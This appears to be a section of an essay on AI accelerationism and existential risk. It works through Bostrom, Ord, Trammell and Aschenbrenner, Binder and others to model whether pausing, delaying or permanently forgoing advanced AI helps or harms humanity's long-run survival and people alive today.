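The best reason to accept step 1 is that the remaining problems are so hard. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an Effective Altruism Forum post for people who think the distant future matters enormously, argues that guarding against every natural danger, ending scarcity and settling other star systems are far beyond present abilities. It says a future without advanced AI would be one of "perpetual technological stagnation". The strongest objection is that there is so much time available. The difficulty of these problems is good evidence that progress without AI would be slow, but much weaker evidence that it would stop. Engineers went from the first powered aeroplane to the Moon in 66 years without advanced AI, and a civilization that lasted a million years would have far longer to solve the rest.

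### Common ground on stagnation

Most people who warn about existential risk from AI should accept step 4, because it follows from the definitions they use. Bostrom lists permanent stagnation as one of four classes of existential risk, and Ord's existential catastrophes include an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a form with little or no value.

The people in such a world need not object to it. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias, Ord distinguishes those that nobody wants, those that some people force on the rest, and those that most or all of the inhabitants want. A society that happily gave up technology forever could belong to the last group, if it lost nearly everything valuable that humanity could have achieved. *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, which compares effective altruists with people who study how progress happens, also treats permanent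 stagnation as an existential catastrophe. An AI safety researcher in this tradition therefore can't answer the accelerationist by saying that life without AI would be pleasant.

Other researchers who study catastrophe reject the tradition itself. *Democratising Risk* calls it the "techno-utopian approach" and objects to its heavy reliance on total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the most total well-being), transhumanism (the hope of using technology to overcome human limits) and a strong form of longtermism. It considers these views too unrepresentative of what people value to guide decisions about everyone's future. Someone who agrees could regard a safe, fair world with roughly today's technology as a success. That is a coherent way to reject step 4, but it also removes much of the usual reason for ranking extinction so far above every other disaster.

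### From delay to relinquishment

Campaigners for a worldwide AI ban in a sense agree with accelerationists about step 2, since they too believe governments could stop AI if they tried. Milder caution would not stop it. A company that tests a model for three months before release still releases it, and a pause in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. Step 2 therefore holds only if restraint is both strict and nearly worldwide.

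The most common objection to the whole argument is that between steps 2 and 3 it switches from delaying AI to giving it up for good. The word "stop" can mean either. Step 2 sounds plausible because even a six-month moratorium stops work on AI, but the loss in step 4 has to be permanent. Verdon made this switch when he spoke of a "hard cutoff", and Vance came close to it in Paris.

Advocates of caution have contributed to the confusion. In 2023 a group of longtermists, forecasters and campaigners, all of whom thought AI dangerous, debated whether to pause it. According to *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate, they disagreed about the basics of what "pause" meant. *Deconfusing pauses* recommends separating a moratorium, which aims to prevent human-level AI for the long term, from slowing, which gives time for safety research and new rules. Accelerationists can fairly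 say that people who want a moratorium would forgo human-level AI for the long term, though even these people may hope to lift it eventually.

Permanence is also a very demanding condition. Suppose that in any given year there is a chance h that people lift a ban. The chance that it is still in force after t years is

(1 − h)ᵗ

If h, the yearly chance of repeal, is 1%, the ban lasts about a century on average. It has a 37% chance of surviving for a hundred years and a 0.004% chance of surviving for a thousand. For the ban to have even odds of lasting ten million years, h would have to be below one in fourteen million. As far as anyone can tell from a few thousand years of records, no government, religion or treaty has been that stable.

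The chance of repeal need not stay constant, however. A regime that could watch all its subjects might become harder to remove each year, and step 3 needs some mechanism of this kind. Ordinary political caution doesn't supply one. Step 1 also works against step 3, because if AI really is the only way to cure ageing and reach the stars, every generation under a ban will have an excellent reason to lift it. (Humanity might also die of something else before it did so, and the likelihood of that depends on the background risk.)

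### A delay with no reachable end

Accelerationists accused of confusing a delay in AI with forgoing it can fairly answer that a delay with no reachable end condition amounts to forgoing AI in practice. The clearest example is a law that permits advanced AI only after someone proves it perfectly safe.

A less obvious problem arises when the restraint prevents people from meeting the condition for lifting it. Suppose a ban lasts until researchers demonstrate that they can control systems more capable than today's. If demonstrating this requires building such a system, which the ban forbids, the condition cannot be met, even if it sounds modest. Barnett's point that cars and anaesthesia became safe through use is strongest here. The drafters of a ban could avoid this problem by allowing researchers to build and study more capable systems in closed laboratories, which would sacrifice some safety,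 or by accepting evidence from smaller models.

Barnett described the political version of this worry in 2023, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He thought that moratoriums on technology tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans, a pattern that only the historical record can confirm. He put the chance of an indefinite pause on AI at 10% to 50%. He considered proposals for an indefinite pause substantially worse than proposals for a brief one, and probably harmful on balance, but he accepted that other kinds of AI regulation might be desirable.

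Barnett's estimate is the closest anyone has come to giving a probability for steps 2 and 3, but it is for an indefinite pause, which has no set end date and could still be lifted. Legislatures repeal some laws without end dates every year. If one indefinite pause in ten lasted forever, his range would imply a 1% to 5% chance of relinquishment, which would still be a large existential risk.

People can also revise an unreachable condition. By 2060 they may understand AI much better than they did in 2030, and may replace a demand for proof with a test that a system can pass. So whether anyone can amend a restraint matters more than how strict it is at first. A treaty that expires unless its members renew it puts the burden on those who want to continue it. If the treaty instead continues until every member agrees to end it, one government can keep it in force for all of them. Accelerationists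 would be right to object to that clause even if they accepted the rest.

### The two halves of *Astronomical Waste*

Even a delay that is certain to end might seem to cause a terrible loss, which Bostrom (2003) tried to calculate in *Astronomical Waste*. The paper begins by describing suns "heating empty rooms" and usable energy running down across the universe while humanity stays on one planet. The passage closely resembles the founding notes of effective accelerationism, which appeared nineteen years later. But Bostrom was concerned with the people who might live on that energy, whereas Jezos treats capturing it as what the universe favours.

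Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and contains about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilization might use the output of one star to run computers capable of 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so if a simulated mind can have experiences like ours, each star could support

10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵

people at a time, and the supercluster could support 10³⁸. If they lived for about a century each, every century of delay would cost 10³⁸ possible lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss comes to roughly 10²⁹ lives for each second.

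Bostrom made a second estimate, based on ordinary humans, for readers who doubt that a computer could be a person. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. He stresses that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge. By this reckoning, someone who brought space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any philanthropist in history.

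The estimate also explains why Bostrom would count even a happy stagnation as a catastrophe. If ten billion people at a time lived century-long lives on Earth for a billion years, there would be 10¹⁷ lives in total, a millionth of the number that the supercluster could hold in a single century, even on the lower estimate.

But Bostrom then argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care more about whether humanity spreads through space than about how soon. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the accessible future lasts at least a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses at most 1% of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains 1% of the whole future, so Bostrom concludes that it would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". He therefore advises utilitarians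 to minimize existential risk.

Accelerationists tend to cite only the first half of Bostrom's paper, which counts the lives lost with each second of delay, while their critics focus on the second half, which compares that loss with all the lives at stake. Taken alone, the number of lives lost per second is a very strong argument for speed, but a century of delay is only about one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. The paper's abstract says the lesson is to maximize the safety of technological development rather than its pace, so an accelerationist who cites only the first half is using Bostrom's numbers against his conclusion.

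The phrase "astronomical waste" has contributed to the confusion. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers usually use it to mean the cost of humanity failing to spread through space, for example because it has died out, whereas Bostrom's subtitle refers to the cost of delay. The two costs differ by a factor of millions.

Critics can also claim too much for the second half of Bostrom's argument. His advice to minimize existential risk also counts against any restraint that might become permanent. He shows that, for someone who cares about all future lives equally, reaching a good future sooner is worth almost nothing compared with a better chance of reaching it at all, but he does not show that caution improves that chance.

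### A century's delay and one point of risk

While humanity waits, the energy of stars goes to waste and some galaxies move out of reach. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light or a spacecraft that leaves Earth today can never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that we can still influence the affectable universe. It is a sphere around Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured with the expansion of space factored out, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

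The radius shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a small fractional change in the radius changes the volume by three times as much:

annual loss = 3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion. In absolute terms, it is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. In *The Precipice*, he acknowledges that this loss might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste", but argues that only the relative loss matters.

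If settlement depends on advanced AI, delaying AI by a century would postpone settlement by about a century, a loss of roughly one part in fifty million. If a century of preparation would cut the transition risk from 10% to 9%, the delay would raise the chance of success from 90% to 91%. This calculation ignores the other dangers humanity would face in the meantime and counts success as reaching every galaxy still in range.

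| Policy | Galaxies still in reach | Chance of surviving the transition | Expected galaxies reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build advanced AI now | 20 billion | 90% | 18 billion |
| Build it a century later | 20 billion minus about 300 | 91% | 18.2 billion minus about 270 |

The delay gains about 200 million galaxies on average and loses about 300 galaxies. Even a much smaller improvement in safety would justify the wait. By Ord's estimate, the affectable universe takes 50 million years to lose 1% of its volume and about a billion years to lose 20%. He adds that a year's wait would offset its own losses if it made the eventual spacecraft faster by one part in five billion.

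Ord assumes the standard model of cosmology, and warns that his limits might not apply if a theory without accelerating expansion replaced it. Some evidence already casts doubt on the model. But an error in the rate of galaxy loss would have to be enormous to change the comparison, because cutting risk by one percentage point is worth about half a million times as much as the galaxies lost in a century. Slower spacecraft would also make little difference. A civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, but it would lose almost the same proportion of them each year.

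Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, questioned whether delay causes even this small loss. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because an outside event destroys it, a year's delay loses a year at the most advanced stage. If humanity instead ends at a certain stage of development, a slower civilization reaches that stage later and may lose nothing. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies that most of the value probably lies in futures that end from outside causes, and that faster progress helps most in those. If this is right, delay does lose some value, but Bostrom's comparison already includes that loss.

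### What would overturn the arithmetic

The calculation depends on giving a life in a million years the same weight as a life today. Economists often give benefits less weight the later they come, and even a low discount rate changes the result greatly. At an annual discount rate of r, a delay of d years multiplies the value of everything after it by about e^(−rd). A one-percentage-point cut in risk is then worth a delay of roughly 0.01/r years.

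| Yearly discount rate | Delay that a one-point cut in risk would justify |
|---|---|
| None | More than 10 million years |
| 0.01% | About 100 years |
| 0.1% | About 10 years |
| 1% | About 1 year |
| 3% | About 4 months |

Bostrom thought that delay would still be an enormous loss under some discounting. But his ten-million-year figure holds only if the discount rate is no more than about one part in a billion a year. Utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral purposes because they think people's suffering matters equally whenever they live.

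An accelerationist who discounts the future can still defend haste, but must give up most of the claim that stagnation would be an existential catastrophe. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit 500 years away counts for less than a hundredth of the same benefit today. Permanent stagnation is then barely worse than stagnation that ends after five centuries. The large populations of the distant future hardly count, so the remaining argument is about the next few generations.

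Bostrom devotes the last part of his paper to the person-affecting view, which breaks the calculation in another way. If only people who already exist matter, and none of them will live to see humanity settle the stars, then extinction takes perhaps forty years of life from each of them. He puts that on roughly the same scale as world poverty and disease. But he thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to breakthroughs that let some people now alive survive long enough to benefit from space settlement. They might gain perhaps billions of years of experience, so speed would matter a great deal, because anyone who died of old age first would miss out. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh that risk against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

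The end of *Astronomical Waste* therefore supports accelerationists better than the beginning does, but it supports the lives-lost claim rather than the stagnation claim.

The future may also be much shorter than Bostrom supposed. *Summary: High risk, low reward* describes a model in which each century brings a further risk of extinction. If the risk and the value of each century stay the same, removing this century's risk entirely is worth no more than one extra century. Suppose the risk is 10% a century. Humanity can then expect about nine more centuries, and cutting this century's risk to 9% adds about ten years, far less than Bostrom's ten million. Bostrom's figure depends on the danger being mostly temporary, so that a civilization that survives the launch of advanced AI can expect to last. Many advocates of caution believe this about AI, but it is an additional assumption. If it is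 false, permanent stagnation is also a much smaller loss than accelerationists suppose, because humanity could not expect a long future anyway.

The objection that does most to help the stagnation claim is that the delay might never end. Bostrom and Ord measure the cost of arriving late, so their figures say nothing about a civilization that never sets out. Suppose again that a delay cuts the transition risk from 10% to 9%, but has a probability s of becoming permanent, in which case all of humanity's potential is lost. The delay is worthwhile only if

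0.91 × (1 − s) > 0.90

which means that s must be below about 1.1%. If the delay cut the transition risk to 5%, s could be as high as 5.3%. As a rule of thumb, a delay pays if it removes more percentage points of AI risk than it adds in the risk of permanent stagnation. Its length hardly matters, except that a longer delay may be more likely to become permanent.

A 1% chance of lasting forever would be very hard to defend for a six-month pause with an automatic end date, but it is not absurd for a worldwide ban run by a permanent body with no agreed condition for lifting it. If such a ban has a 50% chance of becoming indefinite, the top of Barnett's range, and one in ten indefinite bans never ends, the chance of relinquishment is 5%. On those numbers, someone should oppose the ban if they think it would cut the transition risk from 10% to 9%, and support it if they think it would cut the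 risk to 2%.

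## Mathematical models of technological speed and long-run survival

Economists and AI researchers have built models that can test the background-risk claim by showing when the other dangers humanity faces would make waiting for safer AI a mistake. The models below are based on the impersonal view, so they exclude deaths from ordinary causes during a delay.

### Less time at each dangerous level

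The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an investment fund, give the most developed version of the argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They assume that the hazard rate, the yearly chance that human activity causes an existential catastrophe, depends on the level of technology, A. Each level brings dangers, such as the ability to engineer viruses, and protections, such as vaccines, which together determine the hazard rate, δ(A). If the hazard rate summed over all future years is X, the chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X).

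As long as technology keeps advancing, it passes through each level once, so one can also add up the hazard level by level:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress at level A. If humanity moves through a range of levels twice as fast, it spends half as long there, and that range adds half as much to the total.

Suppose today's technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year, the next stage carries 0.3%, and everything after that is practically safe.

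| Path | Years at today's stage | Years at the next stage | Total hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal progress | 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Progress at double speed | 25 | 25 | 0.10 | 90% |
| A ten-year halt now, then normal progress | 60 | 50 | 0.21 | 81% |
| Permanent stagnation now | No end | None | Infinite | 0% |

At double speed, the more dangerous stage arrives 25 years early, and people living through it might well blame the acceleration. But the acceleration still improves the odds of survival, because both stages end sooner. If technology jumps ahead only temporarily and then falls back to its old path, total risk can rise or fall.

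Permanent stagnation is fatal because even a small yearly hazard keeps adding up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 state. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

A stagnant world with a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe would still have an even chance of lasting about 700 years. It could expect to last far longer if only natural dangers remained, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, since researchers put the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 a year. Acceleration improves long-run survival only if advanced technology eventually pushes the annual risk towards zero. If the risk levelled off at one in a million instead, catastrophe would still be certain in the end, however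 fast technology advanced.

The ten-year halt in the table lowers the chance of long-run survival by about one percentage point, while permanent stagnation reduces it to zero. Some readers have conflated the two. In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, Web Smith uses the stagnation result to argue against pauses, because a pause "merely increases exposure time". That is correct if speed creates no danger of its own, but the extra exposure lasts only as long as the pause.

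### Growth and the price of safety

So far nothing explains why future technology should be safe. If progress has raised the hazard up to now, a faster journey to safety is not much comfort to someone who doubts that safety lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Consumption is A × x, where x is the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy. The rest pays for precautions, such as pandemic detection, or disappears because the planner bans risky products. The hazard is

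δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard and halving x cuts it by three-quarters. A society that did both would consume exactly as much as before and face half the hazard.

Whether people would choose this depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. A poor society accepts new dangers to get more food and housing because it needs them badly. A rich society gains less from further consumption and has more to lose, so it buys more safety. The hazard therefore first rises and then falls. This pattern is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who described a similar curve for inequality. Long-run survival is possible in this model only if doubling a person's consumption more than halves the value of an extra dollar to them. Growth that keeps slowing down can also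 be fatal, because the hazard may then fall too slowly for its total over time to stay finite.

The simulation begins in 1949, with a hazard of about 0.1% today and a peak roughly 25 years from now, and gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from here on. A ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt to all technological progress, which is far broader than any AI pause, would lower it by about 0.65 points. So even in a model built by proponents of growth, such a halt does limited damage to humanity's chance of survival.

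The philosopher David Thorstad considered the Kuznets curve the best argument that the current danger is temporary. But he objected that consumption drove the risk in a 2020 version of the model, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology, as *Summary* explains. In the 2024 version, technology drives the risk directly, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his criticism.

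Their model also assumes a planner who makes wiser choices than most governments do. They cite researchers who argue that actual spending on preventing catastrophe is far below what even a fairly short-sighted planner would choose. They accept that acceleration may stop helping or do harm if policy is bad enough for long enough.

Regulation is one of the main ways the hazard falls in the paper, which complicates using it to argue against AI regulation. Growth helps partly because it brings strict regulation sooner. The authors mention that some might read Andreessen's manifesto as opposing any large sacrifice for safety. They write that if such opposition is right, it is "not for reasons presented in this paper".

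### When speed adds to the danger

The result in favour of speed assumes that everything affecting the hazard moves forward together. Suppose instead that some protections improve only with the passing of years, as treaties and public understanding might. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is

δ = A / (1 + t)²

with t in years. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of (1 + t), the total hazard is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls too slowly, the total becomes infinite, and survival becomes impossible. Many AI safety researchers fear something like this, because they think that understanding advanced systems takes time which faster development would not provide. An accelerationist can reply that better AI will also speed up safety research, which would put the protections back on the same clock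 as the dangers.

The assumption also matters because an AI pause slows one technology and leaves the rest alone. Slowing only AI could be worse than slowing everything if AI would remove more danger than it creates, but it could be much better if AI is the most dangerous technology on the way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of research.

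A reader of an early draft raised a different problem in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The reader expected the hazard to drop almost to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. The disagreement is about where danger comes from. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes state risks, which come from being in a certain condition and grow with the time spent in it, from transition risks, which come from moving to a new condition. Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, while the launch of a superintelligence is mostly a transition risk.

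Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If policy stays the same, doubling the speed over a range of technology then multiplies the total hazard of that range by 2^(ζ−1).

| ζ | Where the danger comes from | Effect of doubling the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Living with a technology | Total hazard halves |
| 1 | Each discovery, by a fixed amount | No change |
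| 2 | Discoveries, and more so when they come close together | Total hazard doubles |

When ζ is 1, the speed of progress doesn't change the total danger, just as it makes no difference in Russian roulette whether the player pulls the trigger six times in a minute or in a year. The only way to reduce the danger is to stop. If all the danger comes from transitions, permanent stagnation is therefore the safest path, the reverse of the earlier result.

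A good policy response can change this too. Once a society is paying for safety, faster progress gives it a reason to pay more, and acceleration reduces risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the simulation's figures that limit is 5, but it stays at 1 until people start paying for safety, which in the simulation is about 25 years from now. The paper also cautions that its formula favours precautions that protect against many dangers at once, such as testing wastewater for viruses, rather than safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

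In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage that 2PM quotes, transition risk can put an upper limit on that rate, but the rate stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. This is a good argument against stopping technology permanently, but it has little bearing on whether to stop training one kind of AI model for six months.

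### Bringing the end forward as well

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord examines a simpler argument for speed, which doesn't depend on progress making humanity safer. Life has tended to get better as science, technology and institutions improved. If all of these improvements were brought forward by a year, every later generation would live at a slightly more advanced stage, so the benefit would seem to last forever.

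The result depends on whether humanity ends on a fixed date or at a certain stage of development. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humanity has ten years left, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. If progress moves forward by a year and the end date stays fixed, the years are worth 2 to 11, a total of 65. If the end also comes a year sooner, the years are worth 2 to 10, a total of 54, because humanity has skipped the first year without gaining one at the end. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, which brings the listener to the best songs sooner but leaves one fewer song to hear.

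Faster progress might bring a nuclear war, the exhaustion of some vital resource or a fatal invention sooner, but it would not change when an asteroid strikes or the Sun dies. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he insists that he is not arguing against progress. He complains that historians can document every past benefit of progress without addressing whether it also shortens humanity's future.

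He considers several ways to rescue the argument. The one he finds promising is that the last years may be far better than the present ones. If they are ten times as good, advancing progress gains ten units and loses one when the end date is fixed, but loses one and gains nothing when the end date moves. Advancing progress is then worthwhile if the chance of a fixed end date is above 10%. Since nobody knows how good the distant future will be, this could be a strong defence.

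Discounting the future would also favour speed. Ord answers that progress would then be good only because society neglects the last generations, which he thinks few supporters of progress would want to say. Others argue that growth keeps society stable. Ord finds this plausible, but points out that it might justify speeding up an economy growing at 2% a year but not one growing at 5%.

Progress might also lengthen humanity's future by protecting it. Ord would welcome a good argument for this, but he notes that natural risk is less than one in 1,000 per century, while progress seems to have created larger risks. He thinks advancing only some kinds of progress could do a great deal of good. However, if advancing everything were harmful and advancing some parts were helpful, advancing only the remaining parts would be worse than advancing everything, and those parts might include the technologies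 accelerationists most want.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer the kind of argument Ord asks for, because in their state-risk model faster progress means fewer years of danger. Ord calls their way of combining state and transition risks promising. His objection weakens the claim that sooner is always better, but he says it does not directly undermine the view that progress is better than stasis.

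### How long to wait for AI

In the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one reader, thinking of human-level AI, doubted that the argument for speed holds if the peak of danger is high enough. But if humanity has to pass through the peak and can't lower it, passing through quickly is still better, however high the peak is. The objection works if people can wait where the danger is low and use the time to make the passage safer.

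Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, calculates how long that wait should be. Let S(t) be the chance that humanity survives until year t, and p(t) the transition risk if someone launches a superintelligence then. Binder assumes that a successful launch ends all other existential risk. The chance of a good outcome is

P(t) = S(t) × (1 − p(t))

If b is the background risk, another year of waiting helps as long as

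yearly fall in p > b × (1 − p)

In other words, humanity should delay the launch as long as another year of safety work removes more AI risk than the year adds in background risk. The factor (1 − p) appears because losing a year matters less if the launch might have failed anyway.

In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls by a tenth each year, so humanity should launch once the AI risk is down to about 1%. If it started at 10%, the wait would last a little over twenty years and raise the chance of a good outcome from 90% to about 97%. But as long as some background risk never goes away, Binder's rule eventually favours launching, even if the system is still quite dangerous.

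Binder also points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the AI risk fell to about 9%. Publishing a safety technique that cut the AI risk from 12% to 8% could then do harm, because that government would launch even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

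*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) also compares the risk added by delaying superintelligence with the risk removed by further research, using estimates from Ord's *The Precipice*. State risks other than AI, mostly nuclear war and environmental damage, come to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. Each year of waiting would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

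McAleese thinks other new technologies give a better reason to hurry. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen human-made dangers add up to about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is a little under 0.1% a year, less than a tenth of the yearly gain that McAleese expects. But if synthetic biology is about to bring most of that danger, a well-behaved superintelligence could be worth having first, as Bostrom argued about nanotechnology. McAleese would rather slow the other dangerous technologies too, though he admits that countries may find it hard to agree to do so.

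The simplest way to see the difference between stagnation and delay is to put both into one calculation. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years of stagnation is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

and the chance of surviving a ten-year delay is about 99%. If the transition risk is 10% today, launching now gives a 90% chance of success. Launching in ten years gives 0.99 × (1 − p), which is higher than 90% once p is below about 9.1%. The delay pays if ten years of work remove nine-tenths of a percentage point of AI risk.

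| Background risk per year | Chance of surviving 1,000 years of stagnation | Chance of surviving a ten-year delay | AI risk must fall from 10% to below this, for a ten-year delay to pay | The same for a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 97% | 99.97% | 9.97% | 9.999% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 99% | 9.1% | 9.95% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 90% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

If the background risk were 1% a year, accelerationists would be right to oppose a ten-year delay unless it removed nearly all the danger from AI. But that figure also implies that humanity has only about a 37% chance of surviving another century without AI. Even at that rate, a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by half a percentage point.

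These models support the case against permanent stagnation if advanced technology can make the world much safer. Whether they support the case against a limited delay depends on disputed numbers.

### Which numbers are guesses

Some of the models' inputs rest on evidence. The fossil record and humanity's long survival limit how high the natural risk of extinction could plausibly be. Economists have also estimated how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, although their studies were not about extinction.

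The background risk of 0.1% a year is a guess that Trammell and Aschenbrenner took from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. Ord's figures are his own considered judgements. No one can check them against past cases, because humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe.

The claim that AI would remove the background risk is also a guess. If AI removed only half of that risk, each year of waiting would add half as much avoidable danger.

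The transition risk is even less certain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a figure of 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That figure is for a full-speed advance, over 18 months, from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The paper also cites a forecast of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%.

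The timing rule also depends on how fast a delay would reduce that risk. McAleese's figure of one point a year is a rough guess, and he describes *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* as the final project of a course. He says waiting could also make AI more dangerous. Chips would keep getting cheaper, so more groups, including careless ones, could afford to build a superintelligence, and a war between great powers could destroy the cooperation that safety needs.

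Gan's model has the same gap, though it covers months rather than the years that Binder and McAleese study. He uses a version of Binder's timing condition, which Bostrom also used in a 2026 paper. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict outside assessment of risks could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. He models the assessment as a one-year pause at the start of the climb, and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to achieve that cut. Existing AI systems would still pose some danger during the pause, but in his scenario the research removes about fifty times as much danger as the pause adds. This result can't confirm the AI Futures Project's judgement, because Gan chose the productivity of research to match it.

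As Gan writes, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. McAleese's guess of that amount would justify a delay of many years. Barnett doubts that extra years of preparation would help much, and if he is right, even a short delay might not be worthwhile.

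## Mathematical models of delay for people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of ageing and disease. Models of background risk exclude these deaths because they don't threaten humanity's survival, but the lives-lost claim is entirely about them. If a superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, each year of delay would result in about 60 million preventable deaths. Andreessen called such delay murder but did not calculate the number of deaths.

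Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models how delaying superintelligence would affect people alive today. He takes the person-affecting view, so his calculations give no weight to the vast future populations discussed in *Astronomical Waste*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die before long without it. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits AI better than Russian roulette does, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

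### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone, for good, the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

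(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The limit is high because the model assumes a large gain in life expectancy. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. That is still several times the median risk estimates of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

On these assumptions, relinquishment would be a terrible choice for people alive today. But the 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show whether to launch this year or next. An accelerationist who cites it against a six-month pause treats a delay as if it were relinquishment.

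On the person-affecting view, a century's delay is about as bad as relinquishment, because nearly everyone alive today would be dead by the end of it. If all future generations count equally, the same delay does almost no harm.

### When waiting stops paying

Bostrom next lets people choose the launch date. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die in the meantime. The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful launch, so a person who survives the launch can expect 1/m₁ more years of life. The chance p that a launch kills everyone falls at a constant proportional rate k as the launch is delayed.

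Waiting a little longer has three effects, stated here per year of waiting:

- The risk falls by kp, which adds kp/m₁ years of expected life.
- The person lives through the wait, which adds one year.
- The person may die before the launch, with probability m₀, and lose a prize worth (1 − p)/m₁ years.

So waiting pays as long as

kp/m₁ + 1 > m₀(1 − p)/m₁

which simplifies to

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

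Suppose m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and the risk falls by a tenth each year, which makes k about 0.105. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk is down to about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes nearly nine and a half years to fall that far.

| Launch date | Chance of living to see it | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Remaining life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 50% | 700 years |
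| In six months | 99% | 47% | 727 years |
| In 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 years |
| In 30 years | 47% | 2% | 668 years |
| In 100 years | 8% | Almost zero | 152 years |
| Never | – | – | 40 years |

With these numbers, a six-month pause adds 27 years to the average person's life expectancy, and even a 30-year delay is only slightly worse than launching at once.

How long to wait depends heavily on the inputs. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, a starting risk of 50% is already below the limit, and people should launch immediately. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the work is soon done. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, it is already below the 19% limit for that rate, so waiting isn't worthwhile. With the same starting risk, researchers would have to remove about a fifth of the remaining risk each year to justify a delay.

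*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* uses almost the same formula as Bostrom but implies a wait of more than twenty years for the same starting risk and rate of progress. The wait is longer because Binder counts only catastrophes, at 0.1% a year, while Bostrom counts every death and so uses 2.5%.

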